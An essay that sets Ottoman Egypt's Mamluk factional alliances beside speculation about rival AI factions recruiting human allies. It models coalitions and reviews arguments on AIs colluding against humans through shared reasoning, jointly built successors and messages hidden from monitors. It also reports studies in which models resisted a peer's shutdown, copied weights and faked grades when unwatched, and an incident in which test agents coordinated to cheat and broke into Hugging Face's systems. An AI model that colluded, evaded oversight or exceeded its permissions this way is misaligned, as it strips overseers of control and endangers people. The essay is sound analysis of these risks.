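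Ibrahim Bey Abu Shanab, the old head of the Qasimi faction, died in an epidemic in 1718, and two of its households then competed for the leadership. Ismail led one, which the chroniclers call the Shawariba, and Çerkes Mehmed Bey, a mamluk of Abu Shanab, led the other, the Shanabiyya. Both names come from words for a moustache. The Shawariba took theirs from Ridvan Bey Abu'l-Shawarib, the chief with the Circassian family tree, and the Shanabiyya took theirs from Abu Shanab.

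Hathaway calls the conflict between Ismail and Çerkes Mehmed insoluble but does not trace it to any particular grievance. The way the factions shared offices may explain it. When the government divided the posts between Faqaris and Qasimis, the Qasimi households had to divide their share among themselves. Ismail, as the most powerful man in Cairo, was the main obstacle to any other Qasimi who wanted the best of those posts, while a Faqari chief was a less direct competitor.

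Dhu'l-Faqar Bey, the Faqari who joined Çerkes Mehmed, had his own quarrel with Ismail, who in 1712 had contested his income from a village. He also led a faction that had lost the last war and was unlikely to beat the Qasimis while they were united. Helping the weaker Qasimi household against the stronger one was an easy way to divide them.

Dhu'l-Faqar and Çerkes Mehmed had a third partner, the governor Muhammad Pasha al-Nishanji. Crecelius writes that the two men murdered Ismail in 1724 at the governor's instigation, while Hathaway names only Dhu'l-Faqar as the killer. The governor may have wanted the fees due on Ismail's posts and tax farms after his death, or he may have been acting for Istanbul against Ismail, the strongest man in the province.

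### From Ismail's murder to the defeat of 1730

Çerkes Mehmed gained most at first. He seems to have been the first bey to claim the title *şeyhülbeled*, head of Cairo. He also forced a governor out of office, probably the same Muhammad Pasha who had encouraged the murder, since Crecelius dates the end of that governor's term to 1725. The next governor, ʿAli Pasha, got Çerkes Mehmed exiled.

The alliance between Çerkes Mehmed and Dhu'l-Faqar had depended on a shared enemy, Ismail, and it did not last long after his death. By about 1727 they were at war. Çerkes Mehmed was operating from Jirja in the south, and Dhu'l-Faqar was attacking his rival's Bedouin allies near Cairo under a governor's order. Çerkes Mehmed now had to face the Faqaris without Ismail's household, which had been the strongest in his own faction. Ismail's followers were unlikely to be eager to fight for one of his killers.

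The fighting peaked in 1730 and killed many beys and regimental officers on both sides. Çerkes Mehmed died, and the Qasimis murdered Dhu'l-Faqar, but the Faqaris won so completely that Hathaway writes of the "virtual annihilation" of the Qasimis.

Some Qasimis survived in Upper Egypt, where the Hawwara took them in. Others stayed near Cairo, including Salih Kashif, a *kashif* (an official ranking just below a bey) who wanted to become a bey. Muhammad Bey Qatamish, the Faqari who then held the headship of Cairo, refused to promote him. The Qasimis could no longer fight a war, but in November 1736 Salih arranged an ambush that killed ten leading Faqaris, and the governor, Bakir Pasha, approved it. Cairo's grandees deposed Bakir Pasha the following year.

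### One household in place of two factions

No single leader replaced Dhu'l-Faqar. Several households of Faqari origin shared the victory, including the Qatamish beys, the Jalfis in the Azeban regiment and the Qazdağlıs in the Janissaries. The Jalfis and Qazdağlıs had both begun as allies of the Faqari chief Hasan Agha Bilifya.

The Qazdağlıs had the most secure income. After their founder Mustafa died in 1704, his successors kept control of the Janissary corps. They received the corps's usual income from customs, coffee and protection payments, and when a Janissary or a merchant under Janissary protection died, they took part of his estate. Hasan Kâhya, who died in 1715, left about 3.5 million paras, and his mamluk ʿOsman Kâhya left 21.5 million. ʿOsman died in the ambush of 1736, but another officer of the household succeeded him, and the household kept its sources of income.

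The Qazdağlıs also no longer needed the alliances between beys and regimental officers that had held the old factions together. They made beys of their own mamluks while keeping command of the Janissaries, so one household held both kinds of post.

The Qazdağlıs still needed luck and a partner. Ibrahim Kâhya, their most capable officer, survived a struggle in 1743 with ʿOsman Bey, a client of the murdered Dhu'l-Faqar. In 1748 the governor Raghib Pasha, on secret orders from Istanbul, attacked the Qatamish beys, who then dominated the beylicate. He broke up their household but soon lost his post. The Qatamish had been the Qazdağlıs' strongest competitors, so the attack helped Ibrahim greatly, though Raghib probably did not intend it to.

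Ibrahim then ruled Egypt with Ridvan Kâhya al-Jalfi, the commander of the Azeban, until Ibrahim died in 1754. The Azeban chronicler al-Damurdashi writes that all the spice revenues and bribes went first to Ibrahim, who gave a third of them to Ridvan. The two regiments whose rivalry had led to war in 1711 now had commanders who shared the profits. Al-Jabarti later remembered these years as a time of peace when even the poor lived at ease. He was writing after decades of disorder, which may have made the earlier years seem better than they were, but the many mosques, fountains and houses built in the period are evidence of prosperity.

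### How ʿAli Bey removed his allies

Ibrahim and Ridvan had each raised about five of their mamluks to the rank of bey. One of Ibrahim's was ʿAli Bey al-Kabir, who later rebelled. In 1760 the senior member of the household, ʿAbdurrahman Kâhya, persuaded the others to accept ʿAli as head of Cairo. ʿAli exiled ʿAbdurrahman to Mecca in 1765. In 1766 rival beys drove ʿAli out, and he needed several allies to return.

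ʿAli Bey found allies in Upper Egypt among Qasimi exiles under Salih Bey, who were living under the protection of the Hawwara. The Hawwara chief Humam brought the two men together, although ʿAli's household was of Faqari origin and Salih belonged to the faction that the Faqaris had destroyed. They stopped the grain boats and tax payments on which Cairo relied. When they reached the city in October 1767, the governor, Rakım Mehmed Pasha, ordered the regiments back to their barracks, which left the ruling beys without troops. ʿAli and Salih entered Cairo without a battle.

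Within about two years ʿAli had turned on those who had helped him. In March 1768 he exiled eighteen mamluks of Salih's household. In September he had Salih assassinated and scattered the rest of Salih's men. The governor tried to depose ʿAli in November, and ʿAli expelled him. In 1769 ʿAli sent his favourite mamluk, Mehmed Bey Abu'l-Dhahab, against the Hawwara.

Humam had governed the south since 1740. He owned 12,000 oxen, hundreds of slaves and some mamluks, and Crecelius describes his territory as essentially a principality. Abu'l-Dhahab defeated the Hawwara, and Humam died in December 1769. The rulers of Cairo then had effective control of Upper Egypt for the first time that century.

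Each of these men had helped ʿAli and could have helped a rival against him. The blockade of 1767 had shown that an exiled bey could topple the rulers of Cairo if Humam sheltered him and grain shipments to the city stopped. The Hawwara had also protected ʿAli's enemies, so he would have had reason to attack Humam even if Humam had never helped him.

ʿAli forced many of the regiments' remaining regular soldiers to retire, replaced them with his own mamluks and took over the customs revenues that had made the Janissaries rich. He also raised ten of his mamluks to the rank of bey. Crecelius notes that the older households had combined mamluk beys with freeborn officers, but in the second half of the eighteenth century freeborn men no longer reached the top of the Qazdağlı household. ʿAbdurrahman, the son of a Qazdağlı chief, had usually given way to more aggressive mamluks, perhaps because he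 was born free.

### Allies beyond Egypt

ʿAli had now removed or weakened every power inside Egypt that could check him, and he looked abroad for help against the sultan. He ruled without an Ottoman governor, using the governor's powers himself, and put his own name on the coinage beside the sultan's monogram. The Ottomans were at war with Russia from 1768 to 1774, and Engel suggests that the war gave provincial leaders a chance to test their limits. She puts the war's cost at about 33 million guruş, against a yearly imperial budget of 14 or 15 million.

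Even so, in 1769 Istanbul asked ʿAli to help install its candidate as ruler of Mecca. ʿAli agreed, and the expedition put his army in the Red Sea ports with the sultan's permission. His commander, Abu'l-Dhahab, used the occasion to tell European merchants at Jidda that they could ignore the Ottoman ban and bring their ships directly to Suez. ʿAli wanted the customs revenue from that trade. His advisers included a Venetian merchant, Carlo Rosetti, and his Coptic secretary, Rizq.

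ʿAli's chief ally in the region was Zahir al-ʿUmar, an Arab shaykh who controlled the Galilee and was in revolt against the sultan. ʿAli also allied himself with Russia. In November 1770 he sent an army into Palestine and Syria, and the next spring he sent reinforcements under Abu'l-Dhahab. Damascus surrendered on 8 June 1771. Eight days later Abu'l-Dhahab abandoned the city and marched home.

Most modern historians think that the Ottoman government bribed him, though Crecelius considers the evidence only circumstantial. Al-Jabarti says only that the two men became alienated. If there was a bribe, the sultan's ministers used the same method against ʿAli that governors had used in Cairo for decades, finding a partner inside the stronger camp.

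Abu'l-Dhahab then fled to Upper Egypt and gathered the exiles ʿAli had sent to live among the Hawwara. Abu'l-Dhahab had broken the power of the Hawwara less than three years earlier, but their country was still the best place to prepare an attack on Cairo. ʿAli sent an army against him under another Ismail Bey, who had belonged to the same master as ʿAli, but Ismail changed sides. In April 1772 ʿAli fled to Zahir in Palestine. He tried to return the following year, was wounded fighting Abu'l-Dhahab at Salihiyya, and died in Cairo on 8 May 1773.

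ʿAli's foreign allies gave him refuge, but Abu'l-Dhahab used these alliances against him, telling his own followers that ʿAli had put Egypt in Christian hands and joined Russia in a war against the sultan's Islamic empire. After defeating ʿAli, Abu'l-Dhahab accepted a governor, resumed payments to Istanbul and renounced the Russian alliance. He continued ʿAli's policy of encouraging European trade, which brought in money. He died in June 1775 while campaigning against Zahir, ʿAli's former ally.

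### Why the winners fought each other

After Abu'l-Dhahab's death the Qazdağlı beys divided into the Muhammadiyya, the followers of his own mamluks, and the ʿAliwiyya, who had closer ties to ʿAli. This split only superficially resembled the one between the Faqaris and Qasimis, because beys often crossed between the groups and the Muhammadiyya's two leaders, Ibrahim Bey and Murad Bey, did not trust each other. In January 1784 the two leaders fired cannon at each other across the Nile.

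One explanation is that the Qazdağlıs no longer had an enemy to hold them together. After 1730 the Faqari label did little to identify a man's enemies. The new groups took the names of dead patrons, so their members shared less of a past than the Faqaris and Qasimis, who had banners and legends. Every successful bey also had his own income and mamluks, and once the Qasimis were gone, his most serious rivals for the headship of Cairo were men of his own household.

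The evidence only partly supports the idea that factions split when they lose their rival. The Faqaris split before the war of 1711 and the Qasimis in the 1720s, both while the opposing faction still existed. Under Ibrahim Kâhya, Egypt was calm for several years without a second faction. The death of a leader who could divide the spoils seems to have mattered more. Serious quarrels followed the deaths of Hasan Agha Bilifya in 1704, Abu Shanab in 1718, Ibrahim Kâhya in 1754 and Abu'l-Dhahab in 1775.

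Such quarrels probably lasted longer when there was no second faction to exploit them. When the Qasimis split, the Faqaris were ready to take advantage, and the contest was over within about six years of Ismail's murder. No comparable faction could exploit the Qazdağlıs' divisions, and they fought each other on and off from 1777 until a plague in 1791 killed the leader of one side and most of his mamluks.

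### Kept, absorbed or discarded

The winners kept some outside allies, absorbed some and discarded others. An ally's fate seems to have depended mainly on whether the rulers of Cairo could take over what it offered.

The beys kept the allies they could not easily replace. The Habayiba controlled much of the Delta for much of the eighteenth century, and the beys had no better guards for the river below Cairo until ʿAli Bey sent troops to subdue the Bedouin of Lower Egypt in 1768. The governorship also survived, because the beys needed a representative of the sultan to make their position lawful, but the governors had little power left. When ʿAli Pasha ibn al-Hakim arrived in 1740, he assured the grandees that he had not come "to provoke crises" or to execute anyone, only to collect the taxes. After ʿAli Bey's revolt, the English merchant George Baldwin called the governor "the mere Pageant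 of Authority".

The regiments are the clearest case of absorption. Beys had once had to court them as partners, but the Qazdağlıs made them an extension of their own household. Absorption also worked in the other direction, as defeated beys who could not return to Cairo married into Hawwara families and became part of Hawwara society.

Salih Bey is the clearest example of an ally discarded by the winner. He was useful to ʿAli in 1767, when ʿAli needed men and a base outside Cairo, but became dangerous as soon as they had won, because he had his own household and a claim to share power. Humam's case is less clear because, although he had helped ʿAli and lost his principality two years later, he had also sheltered ʿAli's enemies. The Hawwara had by then survived for almost forty years after the Faqari victory, which suggests that an ally with its own land and horsemen could survive as long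 as nobody in Cairo was strong enough to conquer it.

Factions still needed allies after discarding one. When the Qazdağlıs fought each other, the losers took refuge in Upper Egypt, as the Qasimis had done. Ismail Bey, who held Cairo after an Ottoman army drove out Ibrahim and Murad in 1786, took in mercenaries from Albania and the Balkans.

European merchants could not always rely on a bey's protection. In 1779 the beys persuaded a group of them to unload their goods at Suez for transport to Cairo, then let Bedouin seize the caravan. Five of the merchants died in the desert. Ibrahim and Murad later demanded so much money from the French merchants that several trading houses went bankrupt. But the French merchants, unlike Salih Bey, had a powerful state behind them. The French government sent the beys a warning in 1795, which they ignored. Crecelius sees the French invasion of 1798 mainly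 as an attempt to recover France's commercial and strategic position in the region.

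## Would AI factions recruit human allies against other AIs?

The beys of Cairo took in outsiders who could help them beat a rival, and often dropped them once the rival was gone. Writers on AI disagree about whether rival groups of AI systems would treat humans similarly. Some expect wars between AIs with humans on both sides, while others expect the AIs to settle with each other and leave humans out. Nobody has seen such a conflict, so both camps reason from incentives and historical comparisons. The systems they have in mind pursue their own goals, plan against opponents and hold enough power to threaten a state. An AI faction is a group of such systems acting together against another group. It might consist of thousands of copies of one program, or of different programs under some agreement.

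### Wars with humans on both sides

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running collection of posts, Barnett expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to join human society. They would campaign for legal rights, get jobs and exchange their labour for property. He thinks such AIs might benefit humans overall, because trade and specialisation can leave both parties better off, and he does not expect them to try to overthrow existing institutions by force.

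He took a similar view of war in an online discussion. He expected AIs to quarrel among themselves as humans do, and saw no particular reason for the fighting to set humans against AIs. Two groups of AIs could fight each other, with some humans on each side. He was not claiming that AIs would simply join today's human quarrels. He also objected to the word "misaligned", which writers on AI use for a system whose goals conflict with what its developers intended. He considers the term relative, since an AI that serves North Korea is aligned with North Korea but misaligned with the United States. He thinks conflicting values alone don't produce war, because institutions can keep the peace.

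Another participant partly agreed, saying that a rogue AI, one that had escaped its developer's control, would quite probably look for human allies, and that rival human groups would use AIs of their own. The participant gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies itself with North Korea. But the participant added that the humans fighting the rogue's coalition would depend on AIs that, though they had not escaped, might also have odd goals and not care which side won. The participant also thought that better technical control of AIs would prevent most such wars, and would probably be easier than ending human conflicts so that a rogue AI had nobody to join.

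The two also discussed how united humans would be. Human groups could form a cartel and refuse to work for any AI outside human control, or each could ally with a different group of AIs. The critic conceded that existing conflicts between human groups make a full cartel much less likely. This supports Barnett's prediction about who would fight whom, but it doesn't show that humans would benefit from the fighting.

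### Why hostile AIs might still combine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expects AIs to form a coalition without humans. Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, asked him on Twitter for the best arguments against a balance of power between AI systems that would keep the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that such a balance might exist but exclude humans. He was thinking of superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, which could verify each other's intentions or jointly build systems they all trusted.

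D'Angelo said that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that lawyers cannot casually wipe out everyone else. D'Angelo said that they would not want to. Yudkowsky agreed about many lawyers, but said that nobody knows how to build even one AI that would care about people in this way, and that a coalition of AIs that didn't care would have no practical reason to protect humans. So his prediction holds only if the AIs can make binding agreements with each other and none of the powerful ones care about humans.

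Thane Ruthenis argues at greater length for the same outcome in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Ruthenis is answering a proposal to control several superhuman AIs by playing them off against each other. The proposal's supporters argue that because the AIs have no loyalty to each other, humans could put each of them in situations where it gains by informing on the rest.

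Ruthenis thinks the AIs could conspire even under supervision. One argument is that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so very capable AIs would come to reason alike. Each could then predict the others' decisions by examining its own reasoning. If an AI concluded that it should join a conspiracy and share the gains honestly, it could infer that the others had concluded the same, without exchanging a message. Similarly, two criminals who know each other well can settle on the same alibi when the police question them separately. Humans would be like a third suspect who hardly knows the other two and cannot guess their alibi, so his story looks false although neither of them set out to betray him.

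AIs could also cooperate by building a shared successor. If each AI learned to state its own goals exactly, the group could design a new AI whose goals were a weighted sum of theirs and give it all their resources. Each member would know its share in advance. Humans could not join such an agreement, because they would not know how to state their values precisely or check whether the successor held them. The AIs could in principle help humans do this, but every extra member would reduce the others' shares. Ruthenis admits in a note that an AI might try to sabotage the successor during construction, but replies that humans sometimes manage comparable projects, such as treaties, and that cryptography might supply guarantees.

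AIs that can see each other's output might also hide messages in it, through odd turns of phrase or unusual programming habits. Ruthenis considers all these methods plausible but unnecessary, and makes the simpler claim that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than they can with weak ones. Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe that meets two industrial nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe's next meeting, and in those talks the favoured nation hints at the offer to gain a small advantage. The other nation grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work, and then makes a better offer than the tribe could have devised. The two nations end up combining against the tribe.

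This explains how enemies might reach a bargain before a slower third party could respond, but not why they would keep it. To explain that, Ruthenis still relies on the more technical arguments about shared reasoning and verifiable successors, which the essay was meant to make unnecessary.

### What readers replied to Ruthenis

One reader said that Ruthenis had attacked a straw man, because some AIs would probably be partly aligned with humans. Those AIs could unite around their shared human interests without much negotiation, because these would be a Schelling point, an option that stands out as the obvious one to choose. The selfish AIs would form a counter-coalition, but they would have nothing in common except the enemy. The reader compared the selfish AIs to the Axis powers, who would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won the Second World War, and the partly aligned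 AIs to the Allies, who united around democracy.

The reply to this objection concedes that the essay had not addressed the strongest argument of this kind. However, Ruthenis assumes that no AI cares about humans, while the reader assumes that several care somewhat. The wartime comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the Soviet Union fought beside the democracies from 1941. A common enemy held that alliance together at least as much as shared values did, and the alliance broke up soon after the enemy's defeat.

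The same reader disputed the story of the tribe. Colonising nations fought each other, with native peoples on both sides, and cooperated very little. When Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, the reader claimed only that their choices affected how badly they fared. The Cherokee did much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of their choice of allies. Even so, the United States expelled most of the Cherokee from their homeland in the 1830s.

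Colonial history supports both sides, depending on the period. France and Britain fought each other in North America with native allies until France gave up Canada in 1763. The peoples around the Great Lakes then found Britain much harder to deal with than when it had a rival. Late in the nineteenth century, the European powers divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves, and in 1900 they sent a joint force to China against the Boxer Rebellion. Europeans valued native allies much more when they were fighting each other than after they had settled their boundaries.

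Another reader doubted that AIs would have any chance to conspire, because engineers usually build large software services to handle each request separately and keep no memory of it. An AI that spent a few seconds checking a hospital patient's treatment, then moved on to the safety of a building, would not know who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching. The reader called collusion science fiction but did not claim that such systems would be safe. This design would make a conspiracy harder, but it is already uncommon in the AI agents that companies set to work for hours at a time. Those agents keep notes and often exchange messages with other agents.

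A conspiracy might also fail because a single AI faction could expose all the others to humans. If five factions each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret, and each decided independently, the chance that all five kept it would be about 59 per cent. Ruthenis denies that they would decide independently. If all five reason alike, they all keep the secret or all reveal it, and having more conspirators no longer helps humans.

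### A model with three parties

A small model can show when a weak party would be worth recruiting. Suppose two AI factions have strengths of 5 and 4, and humans acting together have a strength of 3. Strength means everything that helps a side win, which for humans might include control of power stations, factories, soldiers and the law. The stronger side wins a prize, so any two parties can beat the third.

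The parties then need a rule for dividing the prize. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that coalition partners expect a share in proportion to the strength they bring. Under this rule, each party wants the weakest partner with whom it can still win, because a stronger partner would take more.

| Alliance | Stronger AI (5) | Weaker AI (4) | Humans (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI and weaker AI | 5/9 (56%) | 4/9 (44%) | Nothing |
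| Stronger AI and humans | 5/8 (62.5%) | Nothing | 3/8 (37.5%) |
| Weaker AI and humans | Nothing | 4/7 (57%) | 3/7 (43%) |

The weaker AI gets 4/7 of the prize with humans and only 4/9 with the stronger AI, so it chooses humans. Humans agree because they get 3/7 with the weaker AI and only 3/8 with the stronger one. The stronger AI would also have preferred humans to the weaker AI, but humans had a better offer. Neither AI needs to care about humans for this to happen. Each prefers them because they are weaker than the other AI and so take a smaller share of the prize.

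The result depends on at least one of the AIs being stronger than humans. If humans have a strength of 5 and the two AIs have 4 and 3, the AIs ally against humans because each gets a larger share that way. The AI with 4 gets 4/7 with the other AI and 4/9 with humans, and the AI with 3 gets 3/7 and 3/8. They need no hidden messages or special trust. If humans had a strength of 10, they could beat both AIs together and would need no ally.

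Taken in order, these cases suggest a danger that Barnett's prediction leaves out. As AIs grow stronger, there could be a period when each faction is weaker than humans but two factions together are stronger. Humans would then be the obvious common target, and would become attractive allies only after at least one AI faction had overtaken them. This reasoning assumes that a single number can describe each party's strength, which is doubtful. An AI might gain more from a human ally who controls a power grid than from another AI with the same skills, so it could prefer humans even when they are the strongest party.

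### When a weak ally is pivotal

Suppose instead that humans are far weaker than either AI, with strengths of 5 and 4 for the AIs and 0.5 for humans. The stronger AI wins alone, since the weaker AI and humans together reach only 4.5. Humans can't change the result, so neither AI has a reason to offer them anything for their support. If the weaker AI's strength rises to 4.8, humans can decide the result without becoming any stronger. With the weaker AI they reach 5.3 against 5, and with the stronger AI they reach 5.5 against 4.8.

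A weak party is pivotal when its strength exceeds the gap between the two strong ones. Usually nobody would know the exact gap. If the gap were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, humans with a strength of 0.5 would have a one in four chance of being pivotal, and humans with a strength of 3 would always be pivotal. An AI that could not measure its rival's strength might therefore offer humans something in return for their help, in case they turned out to be pivotal.

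Pivotal humans would still receive little under Gamson's rule. If the two AIs have strengths of 5 and 4.8 and humans have 0.5, humans get about 9 per cent of the prize from either AI. The weaker AI gets 91 per cent by allying with humans and 49 per cent by allying with the stronger AI. It could give humans several times their share under the rule and still do better than with the stronger AI, so a weak party that knew its position could demand much more than its strength would suggest.

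### Deals that might not hold

An alliance is worth less to both partners if one of them may break it. Take a stronger AI with strength 5, a weaker AI with strength 4 and humans with strength 3. If a broken deal leaves the weaker AI with nothing, its expected share of the prize is 4/7 times the chance that a deal with humans holds, or 4/9 times the chance that a deal with the stronger AI holds. It therefore prefers humans if their deal is more than 7/9, or about 78 per cent, as likely to hold as the AI deal. If AIs keep 90 per cent of their deals with each other, the human deal needs a better than 70 per cent chance of holding.

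The stronger AI gains less from choosing humans, so it prefers them only if their deals are more than 8/9 as likely to hold as deals between AIs, which means above 80 per cent in the same example. At 75 per cent, the stronger AI would want to join the weaker AI, but the weaker AI would still choose humans. The weaker AI can accept much less reliable human allies if they are small. If the AIs have strengths of 5 and 4.8 and the humans have 0.5, the weaker AI prefers humans even if their deals are only about 54 per cent as likely to hold as deals between AIs.

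People disagree about whether AIs' deals with humans would be more reliable than their deals with each other. Those who favour offering deals to AIs say that humans have an advantage because they have courts and contract law and intend to keep them. AIs planning to seize power would have to lie and break the law together, and each would know that the others were willing to do so. Revolutionaries who overthrow a legal order often turn on each other afterwards for the same reason. Sceptics answer that, instead of relying on promises, the AIs would arrange for each to keep some power over the others after the takeover.

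Sceptics also doubt that humans would make a good enough offer. An AI that wanted a large share of all future resources would be very hard to satisfy, and one that wanted legal rights would need a government's support, since private individuals can't grant rights that later governments will respect. But some AIs might be content with much less, and a few people could then make a credible offer. Once AIs became much more capable than humans, humans might also be unable to tell which faction was telling the truth when two accused each other of plotting.

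In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein explains why bargains between AIs and humans could fail even when both want peace. He uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. In this model, two parties want the same resources, and a war would destroy some of them. If each has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 per cent, each expects 40 per cent of the original total from fighting. Any division that gives each more than 40 per cent is therefore better for both than war.

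In this model, bargaining can fail when the parties disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance, each expects fighting to yield 56 per cent of what is at stake, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between AIs and humans because test scores do not show how likely an AI is to win a war, there are no earlier AI wars to learn from, and people may assume that AIs will always remain obedient tools. Either party might also bluff.

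A further problem is that AIs may improve quickly and unpredictably, especially if they can improve themselves, so humans could not trust an AI to keep terms that it would later be strong enough to reject. Humans might therefore attack early, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first. Some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power, since letting an AI improve itself, even within limits, would strengthen it, and accepting an off-switch would weaken it. This is a serious obstacle to an alliance because computing power and permission to improve are among the things an AI faction would most want from human allies.

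Goldstein adds that a war could escalate even if both sides wanted to limit it. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or stopped at a coastline because each expected the other to recognise the same limit. AIs may have no cities or civilians of their own, so they and humans would have fewer such limits in common. His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, caps on their growth, and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. The last is close to what Barnett expects AIs to ask for.

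Goldstein writes about a war between humans and AIs, with no second AI faction. Some of the problems he describes would also affect deals between AIs, since two AI factions could grow at different rates and each might hide its strength. These problems weaken the case for human allies only if they affect deals with humans more than deals between AIs. His model also covers only parties of roughly comparable power. He says a vastly stronger party loses so little by fighting that it has no reason to bargain, as with a person who steps on an anthill. A second AI faction changes this, because a party far too weak to bargain with one opponent can still determine which of two opponents wins.

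The greatest danger for humans would come after a victory. If the stronger AI had a strength of 5, the weaker AI 4 and humans 3, humans who helped the weaker AI destroy the stronger one would then face a former ally that could take their share. Similarly, the ally who had helped Çerkes Mehmed Bey against Ismail was at war with him about three years later. Allying with the stronger AI would leave humans worse off, since they would then face a partner with a strength of 5. Humans would be safest if they could stop either AI from destroying the other, because both would still need them. But they would have to change sides when the balance changed, which would make their promises harder to trust.

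### Free bidding and divided humans

Gamson's rule fixes each party's share in advance. If the parties can instead offer any split, no alliance of two is stable, because at least one member gets no more than half, and the party left out can offer that member slightly more and still gain. Suppose the weaker AI and humans agree on 4/7 and 3/7. The stronger AI, which would get nothing, can offer humans half the prize and keep the rest. The weaker AI can then offer the stronger AI 60 per cent and keep 40, humans can offer the weaker AI half, and the bidding continues. A three-way division is also unstable, because two parties can drop the third and split its share.

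In this contest the alliance between the two AIs is no more stable than the others. The bidding continues until something like a deadline, the start of fighting or an irrevocable promise ends it. Ruthenis's argument about speed is stronger here than in the story of the tribe. If AIs can make hundreds of offers while a human government is considering one, the last offer before the fighting starts will probably come from an AI, though it could still be an offer to humans. To guarantee an alliance of AIs, the AIs would also need a way to bind each other that did not work with humans.

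So far the model has treated humans as one party. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) studies what happens when a movement divides. Its example is a conflict between people who oppose replacing human workers with AI and people who promote it. Each movement has a fixed total strength, split equally between its parts, and the parts fight a series of battles. A part's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its strength. A movement wins the conflict when it is ahead by as many battles as its opponent has parts. Park and Tegmark prove that a movement facing a sufficiently strong opponent has the best chance of winning if it does not divide.

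Their formula can also be applied to humans with a strength of 3 against AIs with a total strength of 9. If both sides are united, humans win 25 per cent of the time. If the AIs stay united but humans split into two groups, the human chance falls to 16 per cent, and with three groups it falls to 11 per cent. If humans are united and the AIs split into two parts, the human chance still falls slightly, to 21 per cent, because humans now have to get two battles ahead. It reaches 70 per cent only when the AIs are in ten parts. Two hostile AI factions would therefore not protect humans if both still fought them in turn. No part changes sides in this model, so it leaves out the main advantage a split between AIs might offer humans, that one faction could join them.

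Division among humans also changes the alliances under Gamson's rule. Suppose the AIs have strengths of 5 and 4 and humans form two groups of 1.5 each. The stronger AI now needs only one human group to win, with 6.5 against 5.5, and it keeps 77 per cent of the prize. The other human group can only join the weaker AI. This produces the war that Barnett expects, with an AI and a human group on each side.

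The human group on the winning side gets 23 per cent of the prize, and the other group gets nothing. If both groups had stayed together and joined the weaker AI, each would have had about 21 per cent. The group that defects therefore gains slightly, but the total for humans falls from 43 per cent to 23. If each group fears that the other will go to the stronger AI first, both have a reason to hurry, and that AI can ask for a larger share from whichever arrives.

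## What AI systems have done so far

Nobody can yet test these predictions on AIs strong enough to fight over a large prize, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the assumptions behind them. Researchers have studied whether AI systems favour one another, whether they can win people over or pressure them, and whether people become loyal to a particular AI. Most of the evidence comes from staged experiments or from security tests that went wrong.

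### A taste for machine-written text

The simplest experiments test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, prefer text written by other language models. In one published in 2025, Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own description of each item. The same five models then chose between a human's description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. Every model chose the machine-written product descriptions more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges.

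In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) recomputed the results from 21,828 of these choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. Across all three kinds of item, a model chose its own text about 2 percentage points more often than its general habits would predict. The uncertainty range runs from just below zero to just under 5 points, so there could be a small preference but almost certainly not a large one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both made by OpenAI, showed no sign of favouring each other's writing.

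Familiarity may explain the shared taste. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which models acting as judges gave higher marks to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. A person who wrote in the same style would then get the same advantage. In an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, models preferred passages they had generated themselves by about 15 points, but they may have preferred them because the passages repeated the models' existing beliefs.

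The models in these experiments are old, and preferring one product description to another is very different from forming an alliance. A related paper, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), found that models readily recommend AI as a field for study, work and investment. Changing a job's title to an AI-related one, with every other detail the same, raised the salary the models predicted by about 10 per cent. This is a bias towards AI as a subject, which a model could have picked up from enthusiastic writing about AI, and it is no evidence of how the model would treat another AI system.

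### Models that protected other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) bears more directly on whether AI models would take sides. In its experiments, following a user's instructions would have harmed another AI model. Eight models from American and Chinese developers all acted at times to protect the other model, though no user had asked them to. Some made deliberate errors, some interfered with a shutdown, and some copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

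*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional company told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would shut down another AI agent. In another scenario, a model had to grade its peers. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), it sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought humans were monitoring it, and altered the scores when it thought they were not. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the prompts did not mention protecting the peer. The model learned of its relationship with the other AI from documents it read during the task.

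Models from many developers behaved this way, which suggests that the cause is not one company's training. But the researchers wrote the documents that established the relationship, and the models may have been acting out the part that the story implied. The result would also mean less if the same models resisted deleting a human colleague's work just as strongly, because they might then be reluctant to destroy things in general. In these scenarios, an AI protected a peer from its human operators, so they do not show what it would do if a second AI threatened the peer, which is the situation that matters for rival factions.

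### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The largest case of AIs acting together occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Some of these agents found a way to leave each other messages, and within days hundreds were looking for a way to cheat the test. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

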